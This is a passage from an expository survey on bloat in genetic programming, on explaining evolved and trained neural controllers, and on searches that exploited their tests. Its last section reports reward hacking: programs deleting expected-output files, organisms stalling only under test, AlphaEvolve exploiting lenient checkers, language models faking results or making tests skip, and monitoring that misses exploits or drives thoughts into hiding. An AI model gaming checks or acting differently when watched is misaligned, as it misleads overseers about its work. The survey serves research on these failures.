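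### Charging programs for their length

The simplest remedy for bloat is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a charge for size from each program's score:

adjusted fitness = f − c · ℓ

The difficulty lies in choosing c. If it is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the search produces tiny programs that do nothing useful. Poli and McPhee recalculate it in every generation as

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

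The covariance Cov(ℓ, f) measures how far larger programs tend to score higher, and the variance Var(ℓ) measures how widely the sizes are spread. For a population of only four programs, the calculation looks like this:

| Size ℓ | Fitness f | Adjusted fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 9 | 3.4 |

The average size is 25 and the average fitness is 6.5. The covariance is the average of four products, each a program's deviation from the average size times its deviation from the average fitness: (37.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 37.5) / 4 = 17.5. The variance of size is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) / 4 = 125, so c = 17.5 / 125 = 0.14.

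If each program's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness, the expected average size in the next generation without the size penalty is (10 · 4 + 20 · 7 + 30 · 6 + 40 · 9) / 26, or about 27.7. With the adjusted scores it is exactly 25, because the adjustment removes all correlation between size and fitness. A variant of the method makes the average size follow any chosen course. In one test, Poli and McPhee made it rise and fall like a sine wave.

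In this example, the size penalty also favours the 20-node program over the 40-node one, although the larger program does the task better. Even a milder rule, which considers size only between equally fit programs, can hinder the search. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure*, a theoretical paper from 2018, constructs a problem where this happens.

Engineers often want small programs because they use less memory and computing time. Shorter programs are also usually easier to read, so penalizing size adds legibility pressure.

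### Programs with millions of instructions

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, studied what happens without such a penalty. The task was a six-input multiplexer, a circuit in which two of the inputs determine which of the other four reaches the output. The programs could use AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and their score was the number of correct answers over all 64 combinations of inputs. Langdon let a population of 500 programs evolve for thousands of generations after it had solved the task, usually until some program reached a million nodes.

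A typical program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 could affect the output. By generation 4,000, the programs ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes. In every program, all the code that affected the output lay within the same 721 positions near the root, and almost all the programs shared 82 working nodes. This core changed little over thousands of generations.

In these runs, introns were too rare to explain why offspring so seldom failed. Much of the protection came from subtrees that Langdon calls constants, which give the same output in all 64 tests because their many layers of logic have lost all information about the inputs. Crossover below such a node hardly ever affects the score. When offspring did fail, 90 percent of the parents that had supplied the root were smaller than average. Selection against failed offspring therefore mainly removes the descendants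 of small programs, as the shielding theory predicts. Luke's result is compatible with this, since blocking one kind of inert code leaves other kinds in place.

Once the programs were so large that crossover almost never hit the working code, their average size was about as likely to fall as to rise. This is hard to explain if programs grow only because there are more long programs than short ones. Langdon suggests that bloat has a limit of roughly the population size times the size of the working code, which would be about 250,000 nodes here.

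Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved programs to approximate x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² from 48 sample points. In runs of up to a million generations, some programs reached almost 400 million instructions, although the target formula fits on one line. With a population of only 48, the programs repeatedly grew and then collapsed in size. In separate runs with 4,000 programs, the search kept finding ever smaller improvements for thousands of generations, so some of the growth accompanied real gains.

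### Errors that never reach the output

A program can contain code that runs and computes changing values, yet has no influence on the answer. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how common this is in ten evolved programs for the Fibonacci sequence. The programs had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, and five of them got all 20 test values right. In each test, Langdon replaced the value at every node, one at a time, with a random integer and recorded whether the program's output changed. The output stayed the same in 99.7 percent of the 9,743,720 replacements.

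This happens because most operations lose information. After adding 3 and 5, a program holds only the number 8, which could equally have come from 2 and 6. An error has to pass through every operation between its origin and the root, and its chance of reaching the root falls exponentially with the number of levels. In these programs, each further level stopped between 18 and 28 percent of the errors that reached it. The size of the error made little difference, and the results were almost the same when Langdon added only 1 to a value.

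Two operations accounted for most of the stopped errors. One was multiplication by zero, as in the padded formula above. The other was a function that looks up the program's answer for an earlier position in the sequence and returns a default value if the position is invalid, so an error that changes one invalid position into another has no effect. Ordinary arithmetic can also hide errors. According to Langdon (2021), about 100 nodes of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are enough on average to keep a change from showing up in the tests.

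Selection may not have produced all of this robustness. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) examined a million randomly generated programs, each a list of instructions instead of a tree. About 73.8 percent of single mutations did not change what the programs computed, although the programs had never been through selection. Langdon also points out that software written by people is more robust to such disturbances than one might expect.

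### What a reader can cut

These findings are partly encouraging for anyone who wants to understand an evolved program, because most of the text can be removed and what is left may be short. Banzhaf and Bakurov automated the removal. Their procedure records the output of every subtree on all the training examples, then replaces large subtrees with the smallest ones that give the same outputs. For example, it would replace x + x + x with 3 · x, even if the two expressions were in different branches. On five real data sets, it made the programs two to three times smaller without changing their outputs on the training examples, apart from rare rounding errors.

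When they also allowed replacements that gave only similar outputs, the programs shrank by a factor of 10 to 20, but the best ones lost accuracy. In one case, the rougher versions were a single node, which is easy to read but of little use. Banzhaf and Bakurov conclude that simplified programs are much easier to interpret, but they measured length, and the remaining code can still be roundabout. With Langdon's four operations, one can write the multiplexer in 27 nodes by testing for each of the four data inputs whether the other two inputs select it, then combining the results. The program from generation 400 had 111 working nodes, about four times as many.

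How safely code can be cut also depends on the tests used to show that it has no effect. Langdon tested the multiplexer on all 64 possible inputs, so code that had no effect in those tests can never have one. The Fibonacci programs were tested only on the first 20 numbers. Code that has no effect on those might still affect the twenty-first, so a reader who deleted it could get a different answer and not see why. Langdon raises the same problem for software testing, where every test can miss a fault deep in a program that later affects a customer.

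In evolved circuits, much of the dead material is easier to find. Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017), in *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity*, evolved simulated circuits of 400 gates to detect whether the number of 1s among five binary inputs is even. Only about 10 percent of the gates had any route to the output, and they can be identified by following the wires. Overall, 95.15 percent of mutations left the score unchanged, compared with 0.52 percent of mutations that hit a connected gate. These circuits are robust because most mutations miss the connected gates, almost all of which contribute to the result.

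The same experiment supports Thompson's guess that small circuits have an indirect advantage under mutation. When Milano and colleagues let 20 parents compete, the number of connected gates rose while the circuits were improving and fell again after they had solved the task, although the score did not reward small circuits. With the total number of gates fixed, the circuits reduced the danger from mutation by shrinking the part that works, whereas programs in expression trees reduce the danger from crossover by adding padding. But the small, robust circuits also had fewer useful variations within reach of mutation. Only 17 of 30 runs solved the task with competing parents, while all 30 did with a single parent at a time, a method that does not favour robust circuits.

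### Designs that engineers recognized

John Koza, whose 1992 book shaped genetic programming, produced the best-known evidence that evolution can arrive at designs people already understand. His group evolved electronic circuits in simulation, including amplifiers, an electronic thermometer and circuits that compute squares and cube roots. According to Poli and colleagues, Koza and Poli counted 36 results from genetic programming in 2005 that could compete with human work. Twenty-one reproduced the function of a patented invention or infringed the patent, and fifteen of those inventions dated from the twentieth century. Two more were patentable new inventions, both general-purpose controllers.

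This shows that a search with no preference for human designs can still arrive at them, though how often it does so is less clear. To infringe a patent, a circuit normally has to share the features that the patent claims, so an engineer could compare the two diagrams part by part. A circuit that only reproduces the function might work in an entirely different way, and the count includes both kinds. The count also covers only successes, chosen for performance and novelty, so it does not give the share of all evolved circuits that an engineer could have followed.

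Standard components probably made the circuits easier to understand, because engineers have names and rules of thumb for them. Layzell's oscillators also used ordinary transistors, however, and nobody could fully explain them. Simulation probably helped too, by excluding unintended physical effects, but Langdon's programs ran on exact logic and arithmetic and still became enormous. A penalty for size would have kept those programs smaller, although their working parts might have remained roundabout.

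Readers also need an earlier design to recognize. The patented circuits were good solutions that engineers had already found, and a search with the same parts and similar goals had a fair chance of reaching one of them. Readers can't recognize a new invention this way, even if it is equally simple.

The multipliers that Miller, Job and Vassilev evolved met the first three conditions. They consisted of standard logic gates, existed only in simulation, and were smaller than the best conventional design. The researchers hoped that people could discover general principles of design by studying evolved circuits of increasing size. Their example was the carry in the evolved adders, which works for numbers of any length but which engineers already knew.

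The small size of the multipliers may even have made them harder to follow. Some of the two-digit multipliers share one signal between two digits of the product, which saves gates but ties together parts that an engineer would keep separate. A penalty on size first removes padding, then favors this sort of sharing, and a gate with two jobs is harder to explain than two gates with one job each. Researchers working on neural networks have tried penalizing the connections between parts instead.

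## Evolved and trained controllers: how far opaque networks can be explained

A neural controller offers fewer clues to how it works than a program does, because it is a list of numbers with no named operations and often no idle code to remove. Researchers have still explained several controllers well, including some that were evolved and others trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning with no reward for readability.

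### A neuron as an equation

Many evolved controllers are continuous-time recurrent neural networks. "Recurrent" means that the connections form loops, so activity can continue after an input ends. The standard equation, as given in *Reinforcement Learning for Central Pattern Generation in Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes how the state of neuron i changes:

τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

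Here yᵢ is the state of neuron i, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The output of each neuron j is σ(yⱼ + θⱼ), where the bias θⱼ makes the neuron easier or harder to activate, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from j to i, and it is negative if j inhibits i. Iᵢ is outside input, such as a sensor reading. Evolution sets the time constants, biases and weights, which total 35 numbers for five neurons that all connect to one another and to themselves.

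Finding where the state comes to rest, and how those resting points depend on the input, explains more than reading these numbers one at a time. For example, a single neuron with a connection of strength 8 to itself, a bias of −4 and no input has three resting points, at 0.17, 4 and 7.83. The state returns to 0.17 or 7.83 after a small push away from it, but even the slightest push away from 4 sends it to one of the other two. The neuron is therefore a switch, with an output of about 0.02 when off and 0.98 when on. A steady input above about 1.07 removes the off state, so the neuron turns on, and it stays on when the input ends. An input below −1.07 turns it off again.

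Two such switches, A and B, can be connected so that A excites B with strength 4 and B inhibits A with strength 4. A also receives a constant input of 2, and B receives a constant input of −2.

| State of the pair | Total input from outside the neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|
| both off | A receives about 1.9 | A turns on |
| A on, B off | B receives about 1.9 | B turns on |
| both on | A receives about −1.9 | A turns off |
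| A off, B on | B receives about −1.9 | B turns off |

The pair then repeats the cycle, producing a steady rhythm that neither neuron could produce alone. The explanation does not attribute the rhythm to a single neuron, and it would still hold if all the numbers were somewhat different.

### Thirty walking circuits

In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) evolved three populations of central pattern generators, circuits that produce the rhythm of a movement, to control walking. The circuits had three, four or five neurons, and the larger ones produced better walking. The researchers then analysed the ten best circuits of each size.

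The researchers could divide all thirty circuits into "dynamical modules", sets of neurons that switch together from one nearly stable state to another while their input from the other neurons stays roughly constant. Each module had several stable states, and the walking rhythm was a closed chain in which one module's switch destabilized the next, as in the table above. Many modules were one-dimensional, and the researchers could name a function for some of these. In many circuits, however, the division into modules changed within a single cycle, so a diagram with a fixed box for each module would be wrong for part of every step.

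The wiring and parameters varied greatly from one circuit to another. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher attribute this to degeneracy, meaning that many sets of parameters produce the same dynamics, many dynamics produce the same behaviour, and many behaviours have the same fitness. The common principles appear only in the sequence of switches, so someone comparing thirty lists of weights might conclude that evolution had found thirty unrelated solutions. Relating that sequence to walking also required an analysis of the model's body.

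### Catching circles without a circle detector

In 2003, Randall Beer published an analysis of an evolved agent that approaches circles and avoids diamonds. The agent has no separate parts for recognizing the shape and moving accordingly, as an engineer's design probably would. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark quotes Beer's conclusion that the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". The distinction arises over time, as the network, the body and the surroundings affect one another.

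An explanation of this kind starts by listing everything that changes during a trial, inside or outside the agent. The analyst then follows these quantities together and looks for a plot that makes the course of events clear. One such plot in Beer's analysis has one axis each from the environment (the object's vertical position), the body (the agent's horizontal position relative to the object) and the network (the output of neuron 9). The analyst can then ask when the agent's response becomes irreversible. For this agent, that happens only shortly before it acts.

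Clark calls the analysis a tour de force but doubts that it would scale up to more complex minds. People sometimes know they are making a mistake as they make it, as when someone reads "Do Not Flush" and flushes anyway, but the only evidence of what Beer's agent judges is what it does. A more capable agent might well have inner states that represent circles, and an explanation that treated neurons, limbs and objects alike could miss them. In *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (2011), Carlos Zednik responds to a different objection, that such accounts only summarize behaviour in equations. Zednik argues that some of them describe real mechanisms, which are far more complex and distributed than the ones philosophers usually discuss.

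Explaining one agent may not explain the next one evolved for the same task. Beer and Paul Williams later studied a task in which an agent had to catch the second of two falling objects only if it was smaller than the first. According to *information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, some agents evolved a strategy that relied heavily on the body, while others solved the task largely without it.

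### How information spreads over the units

The absence of separate parts can also be measured. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) uses a task similar to Beer's catching task. Blocks fall diagonally through a space 16 units wide, and the agent must catch those two units wide and avoid those four units wide. It has two sensors at each end of its body and a blind spot between the pairs, so it has to move into position and watch for several steps.

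The researchers evolved three kinds of controller, each with ten internal units that could store information. One was an ordinary recurrent network, and another was an LSTM, a recurrent network with extra machinery for keeping and updating its memory. The third, the Markov Brain, consists of logic gates whose connections also evolve. The researchers evolved 400 populations of each kind for 10,000 generations. By the end, 130 recurrent networks, 64 LSTMs and 154 Markov Brains correctly caught or avoided every block.

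For these perfect performers, Hintze and colleagues measured how much information each unit carried about the block's size, location and direction beyond what the sensors showed at that moment. They then calculated how "smeared" the information was. To score a unit, they took the smaller of the two values for each pair of properties and added the results. A unit that carries 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, and a unit that carries information about only one property scores 0. A second measure applies the same calculation to each property, comparing pairs of units instead of pairs of properties.

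On both measures, the Markov Brains were the least smeared and the ordinary recurrent networks the most. All three controllers evolved on the same task under the same selection, so the difference must come from the type of controller. Hintze and colleagues attribute it to the wiring, because a Markov Brain can evolve sparse connections, while in the other two nearly everything connects to everything else. The less smeared controllers also coped better with noisy sensors, but this trend rests on three averages, and the controllers differ in other ways too.

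A controller can be hard to understand even when its information is localized. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), Marstaller, Hintze and Adami found the workings of both neural networks and Markov networks hard to understand, although a Markov network without random gates can be reduced to a set of logical functions.

None of these experiments included networks trained by gradient descent, which calculates which way to change each weight and then changes them all at once. Hintze and Adami (2022) compared evolution with gradient descent in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, using recurrent networks of 16 units. The networks had to classify eight kinds of block, each shown at three different times. Hintze and Adami evolved fifty networks over more than 2,000 generations and trained another fifty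 by gradient descent, until all hundred classified the blocks perfectly.

The evolved and trained networks had almost the same distribution of weights, with slightly more weights near zero in the evolved networks. Hintze and Adami also measured how well the states of several neurons predicted the next state of another. The information transferred per neuron peaked at groups of three in the evolved networks and groups of two in the trained ones. Random disturbances to the weights also reduced the evolved networks' performance less.

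These differences are modest, and they don't make either group easier to read. In both groups, the amount of information passing along a set of connections did not predict how much the network depended on those connections. The comparison covers only one small classification task, with correct answers supplied for every example, and one version of each method, so it does not show how evolution compares with reinforcement learning.

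### A plan inside a Sokoban player

The most detailed explanation of a controller trained by reinforcement learning concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban very well. Its training is model-free, meaning it isn't given a model of the game to predict the effects of its moves. The agent typically earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

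The agent solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. This suggests planning, but a collection of rules of thumb might also work better with extra time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore predicted that if the agent plans, the network's internal activity for each square of the board should reveal from which direction the agent will next enter that square, and in which direction it will next push a box off it, if ever.

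To test this, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the network's activity for each possible answer. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. With just 160 parameters, a probe could hardly have worked out a plan by itself, but it predicted the agent's later moves far better than probes given the board directly. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

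A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the agent's plan. They built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, 200 to test the agent's path and 200 to test the path of a box. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and push the box the long way in 80.6 percent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random patterns of similar strength. In the first layer, the effect on boxes was much weaker, at 56.2 percent compared with 31.5 percent for random patterns.

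These interventions show that the network contains a plan and acts on it, but not how it constructs the plan. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives consisted mainly of examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a separately trained network of the same type. They also inspected by hand all 96 channels of its memory, each a grid with one number for every square of the board.

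| What the channel represents | Channels |
|---|---|
| future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| future path of the agent, in one direction | 10 |
| paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| the agent's next move | 8 |
| positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| no clear meaning found | 21 |

A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from that square. The plan begins with a few active squares next to the boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, which the network applies at every square, extend this activity one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They extend it more strongly in a straight line than around a corner. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another branch can grow. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses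 the other until only the stronger remains. Other channels then select the next move.

This account leads to predictions that the agent's behaviour alone would not suggest. According to the mechanism, the agent takes whichever route connects first. That is usually the shortest, because each route grows by only a few squares at a time, so the agent appears to prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues set up the memory so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route were both two squares from completion, and the agent took the longer one.

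They also predicted that making the negative values at walls positive would keep the network from erasing blocked paths. When they did this in one large level, the network planned a path straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented erasure in 85.1 percent of cases for channels that hold distant plans, but in only 48.9 percent for channels that hold the next few moves. The researchers think negative values in those short-term channels also have other functions.

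The explanation was also good enough to guide a repair. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on a much larger zigzag puzzle its plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the memory by 1.2 raised the largest version the network could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. Multiplying them by more could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

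Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and the account doesn't include a way to predict when it will switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change the plan for no apparent reason. The channels outside the 59 that represent paths also matter, since clearing their memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 10.5 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for the path channels. The main findings are not limited to one network, because four more, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and similar weights for extending them.

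### Unfamiliar or unanalysable

These cases are evidence that an unfamiliar design can still be analysed. A design is unfamiliar if readers have no ready concept for how it works. It is unanalysable, at least for now, if no available method yields a description shorter than the design itself that still predicts its behaviour in new situations. Beer's catching agent is unfamiliar, but its behaviour is much easier to follow when described with three well-chosen variables. The Sokoban network looked opaque for years but turned out to use something close to bidirectional search, a textbook method.

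The evolved tone chip came closer to being unanalysable, because its timing depended on a physical quantity that nobody could identify. A simulated network has no hidden physical quantities, so if an attempt to explain one fails, the obstacle must be the network's size, its organization, or the analyst's lack of the right concepts.

The Sokoban network's organization was unusually helpful to analysts. On a ten-by-ten board, its memory holds 9,600 numbers, but the network applies the same weights at every square, so analysts had only 96 kinds of number to interpret. Its designers also gave the memory the same grid layout as the board, which lets analysts draw a plan as arrows. The architecture therefore put legibility pressure on the mechanism, although the reward did nothing to encourage legibility. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures may learn a different algorithm.

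Because of these advantages, the Sokoban results can't show that gradient descent produces more readable controllers than evolution does. A fair test would be to evolve the weights of the same network on the same puzzles and repeat the analysis. Taufeeque and colleagues picked this network because researchers already agreed that it planned, so their success is weak evidence of how many other trained controllers the same methods could explain.

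Nobody has yet shown that the methods scale to large networks with less convenient structure. Developing the method for the walking circuits and applying it took two companion papers, and those circuits had at most five neurons. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher concluded that, without other constraints, there is "no compelling reason" to expect circuits to divide into functional parts as they grow. The Sokoban explanation built on two earlier rounds of work with probes and still required people to inspect every channel. That network is far larger than the walking circuits, with 0.8 million parameters just in the component that chooses the move, but it is tiny next to a language model. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that explanations of language models either covered simpler algorithms or, in the most extensive case, held only for the particular prompts studied.

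## Collected reports of searches that exploited their tests

The Sokoban player and the walking circuits did what their designers wanted. Other searches have found ways to score well without doing the task. For example, some of Layzell's circuits amplified stray radio signals instead of oscillating. Researchers used to pass on most such stories by word of mouth, because a flaw they had already fixed rarely belonged in the paper. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* was written to record them.

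"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" presents 32 anecdotes drawn from 90 submissions. Its organizers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and made everyone behind a selected submission a co-author, so the accounts are largely first-hand. Some describe valid solutions that went beyond what anyone expected, or resemblances to living things. Many of the others describe tests that failed, in quite different ways.

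### Falling creatures and deleted files

In 1994, Karl Sims described simulated creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and controlling networks evolved together. In one experiment, a creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. The score did not distinguish walking from falling, so Sims had to give each creature time to topple before measuring its speed.

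Replacing a flawed measure may only lead to a different exploit. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how far the block that started out lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as well as before. They had a heavy head on a long, thin pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

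In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, with a score that favoured low stress on the plane and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. The programs were exploiting a fault in the simulator by producing forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, like a mileage counter, so the simulator recorded no force when the real force would have destroyed the aircraft.

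GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing that could be out of order. In another experiment, a candidate changed the test itself. The test scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. The candidate deleted those files, and with nothing left to compare, the test gave every candidate a perfect score.

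Charles Ofria's organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete with one another, evolved to behave differently under test. Ofria wanted to study how they became robust to mutation while keeping them from evolving to copy themselves faster. So he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

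The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. This required no foresight, because a fast mutant that happened to stall during the test survived it and then outbred its neighbours. Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from them afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

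### What the anecdotes leave out

These cases show that very different kinds of test can fail, but not how often they do. The organizers asked for surprises and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The collection infers from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common, but 90 submissions from a field with decades of experiments are consistent with either a high or a low rate of surprise. It leaves to future work a survey of how often researchers are surprised.

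Ordinary papers, by contrast, tend to underreport exploits. They usually present only the final, successful experiment, so they leave out exploits that researchers noticed and fixed. Researchers may never have noticed others.

The collection probably also makes exploits look easier to understand than they are, because researchers who never worked out why a score was so high had less to report.

### Mathematical search and lenient checkers

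Newer systems have also exploited their tests. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs, using a language model to write the changes and an automatic evaluator to score the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of them and matched it in 36. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in how the researchers had set up a problem.

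One problem involved graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. The goal was to find how few triangles a very large graph can contain for a given share of joined pairs. If half the pairs are joined, the graph need not contain any triangles. If two thirds are joined, at least two ninths of all groups of three points form triangles. As the share of joined pairs rises from half to two thirds, the minimum rises along an arc that bulges upward.

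AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs, each giving one point on a plot of triangle density against edge density. The evaluator connected neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, scoring smaller areas as better. The curve of the true minimum triangle density contains arcs that bulge upward, so a straight line between the ends of an arc passes below it. Halfway along one arc, the line is at about 0.111, while the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose points whose connecting lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible, and its area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which no valid answer can achieve.

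The researchers noticed the mistake because they already knew the optimal curve, which they would not have known for an open problem. They replaced the straight lines with an upper bound that is flat to the left of each point and rises with a slope of 3 to the right. The true curve cannot lie above this bound, so AlphaEvolve could no longer gain by leaving gaps, and it converged on the correct solution.

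Rounding caused a similar difficulty in a problem about polygons, where each corner had to be the same distance from four other corners. An early checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve then put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made the differences too small for the checker to detect. A later score divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the corners together no longer helped.

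In another experiment, evolved programs exploited a second language model. The programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap model that had been given the function. This model was told not to reveal the function, but it sometimes repeated the formula while answering a question about it. The best programs became good at getting it to do so quickly. Restricting the model to "yes" and "no" stopped this, although its answers were often wrong.

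### Measured rates in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models exploit their tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. It recorded every command and file access, and flagged any run where the model took a shortcut, such as reading the grader's own files, altering a test or inventing an intermediate result. The harder versions of the tasks took more work to solve honestly but left the same shortcuts open.

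| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The increase from near zero is too small to be conclusive for any single model, but the rate rose for all 13. At each of the four companies, models trained more heavily by reinforcement learning to reason exploited the tests more often. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

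Exploit rates also depend heavily on the test. Measures such as protecting the grader's files and checking each step reduced the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and hardly changed the share of tasks solved. Sims and Ofria also stopped the exploits in their experiments by changing the test.

Cheating persists in newer models and on longer tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On tasks of eight hours or more, at least 16 percent of successful runs involved cheating. This figure can't be compared directly with the benchmark's rates, because it counts only successful runs and the tasks were different. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) summarizes a METR investigation (August 2026) into incidents in which agents at OpenAI tried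 to find out how their evaluation scored them.

An exploit can spread quickly during training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that learned to make software pass its tests. At two points in training, it discovered a trick that worked in nearly all its training environments, and the rate of cheating rose sharply until staff fixed the flaw. In one published example, similar to GenProg's empty list, the model added a few lines of code that made the test program skip every test.

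Language models can exploit a test without reinforcement learning on the task itself. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which the visible reward left out a safety goal. Without any training on these tasks, leading models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden goal, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. Evolution from random genotypes has to discover each exploit during the run, but a language model may already tend to exploit rewards when reinforcement learning begins.

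### An exploit can be easy to understand

To recognize an exploit, an observer has to know what the designer wanted, but may not need to know much about how the system works. Anyone who watches Sims's creatures can see them fall over without looking at their neural networks. Exploiting a test and being hard to understand are separate properties, as Layzell's radio and oscillators suggested, and there are examples of systems with both properties, only one, or neither.

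| | Explained | Not fully explained |
|---|---|---|
| Does the intended task | adder built from two smaller adders | Thompson's tone chip, Layzell's oscillators |
| Exploits its test | falling creatures, empty list | endless points in Q*bert |

In the last case, an evolutionary algorithm played the Atari game Q*bert. After the player completed the first level in a particular way, the game did not advance to the next level. The platforms blinked and the player kept gaining points, which raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. This was obviously a bug, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives its cause as unknown.

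A model's reward hacking rate is a poor guide to whether people can follow its reasoning. R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, and its reasoning is known for being hard to read, yet it explained one of its exploits clearly. The task was to build and evaluate a predictive model, but the submission checker checked only that a report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. R1-Zero invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Its chain of thought described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure and did not acknowledge that it was cheating.

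The models whose reasoning was available gave an explicit rationale for 72 percent of their exploits. A monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28 percent. Still, OpenAI found that a second language model detected far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. However, penalizing a model for thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide them.

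Whether a model mentions an exploit may depend on whether it has to write anything down to use it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared two ways of optimizing the same model for a flawed reward. One used reinforcement learning to change the model's parameters, and the other left the parameters alone and evolved the model's written instructions, with a second language model proposing revisions. In one of three tasks, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and choosing that answer earned the reward.

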